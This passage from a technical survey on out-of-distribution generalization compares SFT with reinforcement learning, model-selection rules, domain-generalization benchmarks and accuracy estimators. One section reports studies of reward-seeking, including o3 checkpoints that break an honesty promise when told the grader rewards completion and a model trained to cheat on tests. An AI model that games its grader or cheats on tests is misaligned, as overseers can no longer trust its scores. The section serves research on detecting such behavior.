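Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, come closest to a comparison at equal ID scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems and tested it on five math benchmarks (ID) and twelve benchmarks of other kinds of reasoning (OOD). Reinforcement learning raised the average math score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, they used one correct answer per problem, taken from the larger model Qwen3-14B, from the model they had trained with reinforcement learning, or from a mixture of the two. The table includes two of the OOD benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) and ACPBench (planning).

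| Training | Math average (ID) | MMLU-Pro | ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 9.2 | 23.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.9 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| SFT, answers from the reinforcement learning model | 51.3 | 19.4 | 58.0 |
| SFT, 70% from that model and 30% from Qwen3-14B | 51.9 | 21.3 | 53.4 |
| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | 50.3 | 1.1 | 45.3 |

The four trained models score within two points of each other in math, but their MMLU-Pro scores range from 1.1 to 45.7. MMLU-Pro questions are multiple choice with up to ten options, so 1.1 is far below what random guessing would score. The model with that score may often have failed to give its answer in the expected format, in which case part of the gap comes from worse formatting rather than worse reasoning. The ranking also depends on the OOD test, since two of the SFT models beat the reinforcement learning model on ACPBench.

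Both methods used the same problems, but reinforcement learning trained on eight answers to each and SFT on only one. Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the SFT dataset. With about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had used, SFT came close to reinforcement learning on the OOD benchmarks. After they added about 98,000 answers with wrong final results, which may still contain useful steps, SFT matched reinforcement learning. SFT on a dataset of the same size, with 90% of its answers from the reinforcement learning model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, had a higher OOD average than reinforcement learning.

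The result shows that much of the difference comes from which answers a model trains on. It does not show that SFT could have replaced reinforcement learning from the start, because a developer would still need reinforcement learning to produce most of those answers. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the training data, and proposes filtering SFT examples to close the gap in models that process both images and text.

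Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they include more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They used a language model to label the solution methods in the training answers. The labels included 138 methods, many of them rare, and larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. Models trained on the larger datasets also used the rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and solved more questions with them.

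A theorem about a simplified one-layer transformer supports this. Each question has *K* correct methods, and the SFT data mostly contain one of them. An ID question contains clues for all the methods, so the common one is enough to answer it, and both kinds of training reduce the error to at most log(*K*)/*K*. An OOD question contains clues for only one method. A model trained with reinforcement learning answers correctly with a probability close to 1, whichever method that is. A model trained with SFT does so if the method made up at least 1/log(*K*) of the training answers, but is right at most half the time if the method's share was 1/*K* or less.

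For *K* = 100, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%. At most four methods can each have a 22% share, so the theorem guarantees good OOD performance after SFT for only a few of the hundred. The result for reinforcement learning assumes that the model starts out equally likely to use each method. It then learns all of them equally, because each earns the same reward. A pretrained language model uses some methods more than others, and reinforcement learning may strengthen the ones it already uses most. The theorem proves that models with equal ID accuracy can have very different OOD accuracy, but it doesn't show whether SFT or reinforcement learning is better in practice.

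### Predicting the result of the next training stage

Developers often use SFT first and reinforcement learning second, so they also need to predict which SFT model will be best after reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, using hundreds of models and seven math benchmarks. The models are scored on the same benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning, so there is no distribution shift between the two scores, and the results are not direct evidence about OOD performance. But they do show another risk of choosing the model with the best current score, since that model may not be the best after further training.

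In one setting with Llama3-8B, the R² between scores after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and scores after reinforcement learning was 0.43. Repeating the same SFT examples for more epochs kept raising the score after SFT even after the score after reinforcement learning had stopped improving. With Mistral-NeMo-12B, the score after SFT rose for up to four epochs, but the score after reinforcement learning leveled off after two. Training on the shortest example solutions gave quick gains after SFT but lower scores after reinforcement learning than training on a random selection.

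Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is the loss on held-out SFT examples, which eventually rises with too many epochs even while accuracy on the benchmarks is still improving. The other is pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* answers to a problem is correct. If *c* out of *n* sampled answers are correct, the estimate for that problem is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

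where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. A problem that a model solves in 4 of 256 attempts has a pass@1 of 1.6% but a pass@64 of 69%.

Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem in 40% of its attempts. The first has the higher pass@1 (50% against 40%), but all its answers to any one problem get the same reward, so they provide no training signal for GRPO. The second model has a pass@64 of almost 100%, and GRPO can reinforce its correct answers to every problem.

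The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the final score.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

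Held-out losses aren't comparable between models with different SFT datasets, much as the relation between pretraining loss and downstream loss changes with the pretraining data. Kang and colleagues left a third model, Qwen3-4B, out of these calculations because its versions all had similar final scores. Its final score fell with more SFT epochs. All the results concern math problems and GRPO.

### Earning the same reward for different reasons

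The agents that ran past the moved coin had learned a goal that earned full reward in training. A language model can similarly earn reward by working out what the grader will approve of and doing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend, so a test score from the same grader can't distinguish them.

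Moving the coin in some training levels prevented the failure in CoinRun, but a similar fix may not work against reward-seeking. If developers add situations where the grader used to reward the wrong behavior, and correct the grader there, a reward-seeking model that accurately predicts the corrected grader still receives full reward. Training then does not favor the intended policy over reward-seeking.

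Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader by fine-tuning two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, these preferences are swapped. Both copies then faced the same task, and the difference in their behavior measured how much the model follows the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a model might disbelieve it or recognize a test.

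They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
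| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint looks either very honest or very dishonest, depending on the grader preferences described in the invented documents. A control makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply absorb the documents more thoroughly and so react more to anything in them. Across 14 coding tests, Højmark and colleagues also used documents that set users' preferences against developers', without involving the grader. The effect of those documents stayed flat or changed comparatively little during training, while the effect of the grader's preferences grew. However, the size of the trend varied between tests, and all these checkpoints come from one training run. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to cheat on tests for reward raised its average shift toward the grader's preferences from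 33 to 86 percentage points.

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait without rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, if training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to *w*, the average of a trait *z* changes by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Suppose half of a model's answers show some trait, and those answers earn the reward 60% of the time while the others earn it 40% of the time. If *w* is this success rate, the covariance is 0.05 and the average of *w* is 0.5, so the share of answers with the trait rises by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, to 60%. If no answers showed the trait, its share would stay at zero. The trait doesn't have to cause the success for its share to rise. In a toy policy trained with GRPO, a trait that didn't affect the reward became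 more common when it correlated positively with answer quality and less common when it correlated negatively.

Reward-seeking could spread especially well because it is useful in every environment that has a grader. A habit that helps only in WebShop is reinforced only in WebShop episodes. If developers divide a fixed number of episodes among more environments, each such habit gets less reinforcement, while reward-seeking can still be reinforced in all of them. *Physics of RL* supports this argument with a mathematical toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety lets it dominate by the end even when it is rare at the start. The o3 run didn't vary the number of environments, so its results don't test this prediction. If the prediction holds for real models, training in more environments could prevent failures like the 7B agent's collapse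 in WebShop while making reward-seeking more common. Scores from the added environments' own graders would not reveal that increase.

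## Choosing between methods when the deployment distribution is unknown

Choosing the model with the best ID score can be a mistake even when ID and OOD scores correlate strongly across all the models tested.

### How selection turns a weak relation into a wrong choice

Suppose an agent's ID score is the sum of its general skill, which carries over to other distributions, and a benchmark-specific gain, such as points from a habit that helps only in that benchmark's level layouts. After the shift, every agent loses its benchmark-specific gain and another ten points. The scores below are invented.

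| Agent | General skill | Benchmark-specific gain | ID score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 1 | 41 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 78 | 1 | 79 | 68 |
| E | 80 | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| F | 79 | 3 | 82 | 69 |
| G | 77 | 6 | 83 | 67 |
| H | 76 | 8 | 84 | 66 |

Across all eight agents, R² is 0.99 and the rank correlation is 0.60. Among the five with the highest in-distribution scores, the rank correlation is −0.7, and H, which has the best in-distribution score, does worst of the five under the shift. The high R² comes from A, B and C, which nobody would deploy. In Packer and colleagues' control tasks, the correlation was also much weaker among the leading methods than across all ten.

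Such trouble can arise among top-scoring agents because an ID score combines general skill with benchmark-specific gains. If two agents have the same score, the one with the larger benchmark-specific gain must have less general skill. Among agents with similar high scores, the two therefore tend to trade off, even if they are unrelated across all agents.

Repeated tuning makes this problem worse. Suppose the settings of a method vary in general skill with a standard deviation of 1 point and, independently, in specific gain with a standard deviation of 2 points. Their ID scores then have a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 settings is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so tuning raises the ID score by 4.2 points. A fifth of this, 0.8 points, is general skill. Suppose a rival method has 2 points more general skill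 on average, but its developers tried only one setting. On average, the tuned method then scores 2.2 points higher than the rival ID but 1.2 points lower OOD.

### Specialized methods after fair selection

Domain generalization is a branch of supervised learning that aims directly at OOD performance. Researchers train a model on several datasets for the same task, called domains, such as photos, paintings and cartoons, and test it on a domain it has not seen, such as sketches. By 2020 there were dozens of specialized methods, but many papers didn't explain how the settings were chosen, so some researchers may have used the test data to choose them.

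Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight of these methods with ordinary training. Their testbed, DomainBed, contains seven collections of images. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, which took 45,900 networks. They chose among the settings by three rules:

- Training-domain validation picks the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. This is ordinary ID selection, and it assumes that the test domain is similar to them.
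- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains one model per training domain, each time without that domain, and tests the model on it. The setting with the best average is then used to train on all the domains. This rule assumes that training and test domains come from a common distribution over domains.
- Test-domain validation, or the oracle, picks the setting with the highest accuracy on a validation set from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 queries per method and no early stopping, and they don't consider the rule a valid way to benchmark.

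The table gives average OOD accuracy over the seven collections for ordinary training and four of the specialized methods.

| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | ID selection (%) | Leave-one-domain-out (%) | Oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | Matches the mean and covariance of features across domains | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | Matches whole feature distributions across domains | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
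| IRM | Seeks features for which one classifier is best in every domain | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to domains with larger errors | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

No specialized method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any selection rule. With ID selection, ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on the four collections compared, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that it did so because of a larger network, strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning. These are standard ways to improve ID accuracy, and here they appear to have improved OOD accuracy too.

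The selection rule affected the ranking more than most of the methods affected accuracy. IRM ranked eighth of nine with ID selection and second with the oracle. This rise depends on Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose color tends to match the label, where the oracle raised IRM's accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2%. On the other six collections, IRM averaged 1.8 points below ordinary training even with the oracle. Some IRM settings worked well despite misleading colors, but someone with only ID scores would not have picked them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings.

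Later work qualifies the result by showing that specialized methods can help. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared ten methods. In their main comparison, SWAD, which looks for solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, came first under the old protocol and both revised ones, beating ordinary training by 2.0 to 3.3 points.

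Several other methods had less stable ranks. The old protocol started from networks pretrained on labeled ImageNet photos, which resemble some of the test domains. On the Office-Home collection, training only the last layer of such a network gave a higher average accuracy (67.9%) than training the whole network (65.5%), so pretraining probably accounted for much of the OOD accuracy. Yu, Zhang and colleagues switched to pretraining without labels and, on the two largest collections, tested each model on two domains at once. With the same kind of network as before, RSC rose from seventh to second and Fishr fell from third to eighth.

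### The case for and against choosing by ID score

ID selection requires no data from the new distribution, and developers usually have enough ID data to measure small differences. It also often loses little accuracy compared with the oracle. In the DomainBed results, averaged over the nine methods, the oracle improved accuracy over ID selection by less than two points on five of the seven collections. But the oracle's use was limited, so these gains may understate what better selection could achieve.

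The gap was larger on the other two collections, at almost 5 points on Terra Incognita, the wildlife photos from new locations, and 9 on Colored MNIST. ID selection fails when a change lowers the ID score and raises the OOD score. Teney and colleagues found datasets where even the epoch with the best ID accuracy was not the best one OOD. Practitioners cannot tell from ID scores whether a new shift is of this kind.

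Selecting models on an imitated shift can be worse than selecting them on ID data. Ordinary training did worse with leave-one-domain-out selection, which imitates a shift, than with ID selection. This was mostly because accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. An imitated shift is a useful guide only if the same settings perform best under it and under the real shift.

### Were programs really better than neural networks?

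In reinforcement learning, too, an OOD advantage shrank under closer examination. Several studies had reported that programmatic policies generalize better than neural networks. A programmatic policy is a short program, often with readable rules such as "if the car is left of center, steer right". *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared the two kinds of policy in TORCS, a car racing simulator. The neural agents were faster on the two training tracks, with lap times of 54 seconds against 61 on one and 109 against 158 on the other. However, they crashed on all four unfamiliar tracks, while the programs finished every one. Choosing by lap time on the training tracks would therefore have picked the neural agents, despite their worse generalization.

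Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs coped with sharper turns because they drove more slowly. The reward at each step was

β · *V* cos θ − |*V* sin θ| − *V*|*d*|

where *V* is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and *d* is its distance from the center line. On the center line, driving faster increases the reward as long as tan θ is below β. With the original β = 1, this holds for angles up to 45°. With β = 0.5, it holds only up to about 27°, so the agent has more reason to slow down when it isn't pointing along the track.

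With β = 0.5, 13 of 30 training runs learned to complete the easier training track. Of these 13 agents, 76% also completed one unfamiliar track and 69% the other. On the harder training track, only 4 of 15 runs succeeded, but all four agents completed both unfamiliar tracks. A neural network can therefore generalize in this game, though training often fails. But the researchers already knew that the earlier agents had crashed. The new reward raised the lap time on the easier training track from 54 to 77 seconds, so a developer who cared only about that time would have rejected the change.

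A second comparison used Karel, a grid world in which agents train on grids of up to 12 × 12 cells and are tested on 100 × 100 grids. In the original study, the programs received information only about nearby cells, while one of the neural agents received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the nearby cells and its own last action. It had a perfect average return on four of five tasks, on both small and large grids. On two of these four tasks, the earlier agent that received the whole grid also had a perfect return on small grids, but zero on large ones. The difference in observations affected returns on those two tasks only OOD.

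In the third task, a car has to leave a parking space that is tighter in the test than in training. The programs' success rate fell from 26% to 16% and the neural agents' from 86% to 18%. The programs generalize better if judged by the size of the drop, but the neural agents have a slightly higher OOD success rate. If a developer kept only runs with a perfect ID score, some of the programs would also have a perfect OOD score, but none of the neural agents would. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 training cases and all 100 test cases, while six of the 15 neural agents solved all the training cases and none solved all the test cases.

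*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a later version of the paper, attributes much of the reported gap to uncontrolled experimental factors. Unlike the earlier comparisons, it separates whether a kind of policy can represent a solution that generalizes from whether training can find that solution. It argues that both programmatic and neural policies can represent such a solution for the tasks above. The results don't show that the two are equal on every task. In mazes with few walls, where finding a short path takes systematic memory, a program found by search solved every maze. A neural agent with memory mostly failed even on training-sized mazes, so the ID score would already have shown the difference.

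### A small labeled sample from the target

If you can get examples from the new distribution, the most direct remedy is to label some of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect a small labeled set of them.

How many examples this takes depends on whether both models face the same ones. Suppose model A is right on 80% of target examples and model B on 75%, with only A right on 10% and only B right on 5%. Tested on the same *n* examples, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of

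√((0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05²) / *n*) = 0.384/√*n*

If both models are tested on the same examples, about 230 are enough for the expected five-point lead to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance. Testing each model on a separate sample requires about 530 examples per model. Agents can be compared in the same way by running both on the same shifted levels.

When one sample is used to choose among many models, the chosen model's reported score should come from a second sample, because the best score on the first is likely to be too high. If 20 models are all 80% accurate and make independent errors, the best of them will appear to be about 87% accurate on 100 examples. Sometimes a labeled sample can also be used to test one component with little effort, as Träuble and colleagues did with their robot's image encoders.

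### Several OOD tests with one change each

A developer who can't sample the deployment distribution may still be able to list how it could differ from training, such as in lighting, camera position or enemy speed. Changing one factor per test shows which change causes a failure, while changing everything at once shows only the combined loss. Using several tests also leaves less room for tuning to any one of them. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues used the oracle to choose a single setting for three test domains instead of a separate one for each, its advantage over ID selection shrank by 35% to 79%.

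Could one well-chosen OOD test stand in for the rest? To find out, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* uses partial correlation, which removes the effect of ID performance in three steps:

1. For each OOD test, fit a curve that predicts the OOD score from the ID score.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score. The residual is a version of effective robustness.
3. Compute the correlation between the residuals of the two tests.

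With straight-line fits, the result follows from three ordinary correlations:

*r*<sub>12·ID</sub> = (*r*<sub>12</sub> − *r*<sub>1,ID</sub> · *r*<sub>2,ID</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>1,ID</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>2,ID</sub>²))

Here *r*<sub>12</sub> is the correlation between the two OOD scores, and the other two correlations are between each OOD score and the ID score. If the OOD scores correlate at 0.8 with each other and each at 0.9 with the ID score, the partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.81)/0.19, or −0.05. ID performance then accounts for all of the correlation between the OOD scores.

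In one study, researchers fine-tuned seven language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on small samples from the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They measured accuracy throughout training on eight datasets, one ID and seven OOD. The partial correlation between accuracy on two OOD datasets could be positive for one model and negative for another, and neither larger models nor a different training dataset produced a clear pattern. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, was 96.1% accurate ID and 86.0% accurate on MNLI, but only 49.7% accurate on PAWS, where guessing would give 50%.

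These correlations compare checkpoints of one model during fine-tuning, so they don't directly show whether a method that does better on one OOD test will do better on another. The OPT models were also near chance on three of the datasets, so the residuals there must be mostly noise. Still, these results give developers no reason to expect extra success on one OOD test to carry over to another.

### Agreement between models

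Unlabeled data from the target are often much easier to get than labels. The agreement line, already described as a way to estimate OOD accuracy, can then also serve as a check on ID selection. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, describe the procedure:

1. Collect several networks trained for the task. For each pair, measure how often the two give the same answer on ID data and on unlabeled OOD data.
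2. Apply the probit transform and plot OOD agreement against ID agreement, with one point per pair. Ten networks give 45 points.
3. If the points are close to a line, assume that the accuracies are too, and choose the network with the highest ID accuracy.
4. To estimate a network's OOD accuracy, put its ID accuracy into the equation of the agreement line.

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of ID inputs and 80% of OOD inputs, and another pair agrees on 80% and 67%. If the line passes through both points, its slope on the probit scale is 0.91 and its intercept is −0.33. The same line gives an estimated OOD accuracy of about 83% for a network with 92% ID accuracy.

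The fourth step estimates the networks' OOD accuracy but can't improve on ranking them by ID accuracy, because a rising line keeps them in the same order. A refined version, ALine-D, can change the order because it also uses each network's OOD agreement with the others. Across eight shifts with a strong linear trend, its average error was about two points or less on seven and 3.9 points on the eighth. On Camelyon17 and the wildlife photos, where the trend was weak, the error was about five points.

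The method assumes that either agreement and accuracy follow the same line or neither follows a line. Baek and colleagues observed this pattern among neural networks but don't claim it is universal. On satellite images, R² was 0.998 for accuracy and 0.995 for agreement, while on Camelyon17 it was 0.263 and 0.226. For other kinds of classifiers, such as random forests, the two lines had different slopes. The assumption is most doubtful when all the networks rely on the same shortcut, since they can then agree on wrong answers.

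Developers who have only one network can use checkpoints from its training run, though the errors are somewhat larger. It is less clear what to compare for agents, because two agents can choose different but equally good actions, or agree in nearly every state and differ in the one that determines the episode's outcome.

### How other unlabeled estimators compare

Many other methods estimate OOD performance from unlabeled data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods, including agreement, with 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets. It measured how well each method's predictions ranked the models by true OOD accuracy. The table gives rank correlations for three of the better methods. ATC learns a confidence threshold on ID data and predicts that OOD accuracy equals the share of OOD answers with confidence above it. COTT compares the model's predicted labels on the OOD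 data with the true labels of the ID validation data.

| OOD dataset | ATC | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Wildlife photos from new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| CelebA: hair color, tested on blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
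| CheXpert: X-rays, tested on ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

Most of the methods work well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used most often, but much worse on natural shifts, especially those that break a spurious correlation. In CelebA, most blond people in the training data are women, so models confidently classify blond men as not blond, and an estimator that relies on confidence counts these errors as correct answers. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer estimator that uses a model's raw output scores instead of its probabilities. It had smaller errors than competing methods on product reviews but larger errors than ATC on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

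No estimator can work for every shift. If two binary classifiers disagree on 20% of the new images, either could be more accurate by up to 20 percentage points, and there is no way to know which without labels or further assumptions. The main ODP-Bench comparison leaves out ID accuracy as a predictor, so it doesn't show how much these methods improve on selecting by ID accuracy.

Yu, Li and colleagues prefer rank correlation to R² because the goal is usually to pick the best model, and they give three cases where R² is misleading. In the first, a few models with very low accuracy raised R² to 0.91, although the rank correlation was only 0.48. In the second, R² was 0.88 but the rank correlation was −0.91, so the models with the highest predicted scores were among the worst. In the third, a curved relation lowered R² to 0.48, although the predictions ranked the models fairly well (rank correlation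 0.79). Rank correlation also has a weakness for this purpose, because it counts a swap between the two worst models as heavily as one between the two best.

### A procedure for a reinforcement learning benchmark

A benchmark for agents can combine these lessons. The numbers in the following steps are examples, not standards.

1. **Name the shift.** Use a generator with adjustable settings and change one factor per test, such as enemy speed, in several steps. Train a few agents directly on the shifted levels to find out what score is achievable there.
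2. **Fix the conditions.** Give all methods the same observations, reward, tuning budget and rule for selecting actions, unless one of these is the subject of the study. Choose settings by ID score and record the choices before running any OOD test.
3. **Train many agents.** Include a dozen or more methods or configurations, with at least five training seeds each. Test all agents on the same levels. With 1,000 independent levels, the standard error of a success rate is at most 1.6 points.
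4. **Plot both scores.** Show every agent as a point, with ID score on one axis and OOD score on the other, and mark each method's average. Add the score of a random policy. The plot will reveal clusters, failed runs and scores near the maximum that a single correlation would hide.
5. **Report two correlations.** Compute the rank correlation of the methods' averages over all methods, then over the leaders by ID score, such as the top third. Add the OOD score lost by choosing the ID winner. For the invented agents A to H, treated as methods, the correlations are 0.60 overall and −0.7 among the top five, and choosing H instead of E loses 4 points. With only five leaders, even unrelated rankings would give a correlation of at least 0.7 in size almost a quarter of the time, so the report should include the uncertainty.
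6. **Report the residuals.** Fit the trend to established methods, on whichever scale makes it closest to straight, and measure how far each new method is above or below it. A line through all eight invented agents predicts 70.4 for H and 66.7 for E, so their residuals are −4.4 and +3.3. Give the spread over training seeds, and repeat the calculation for each shift, since a positive residual on one may not carry over to another.
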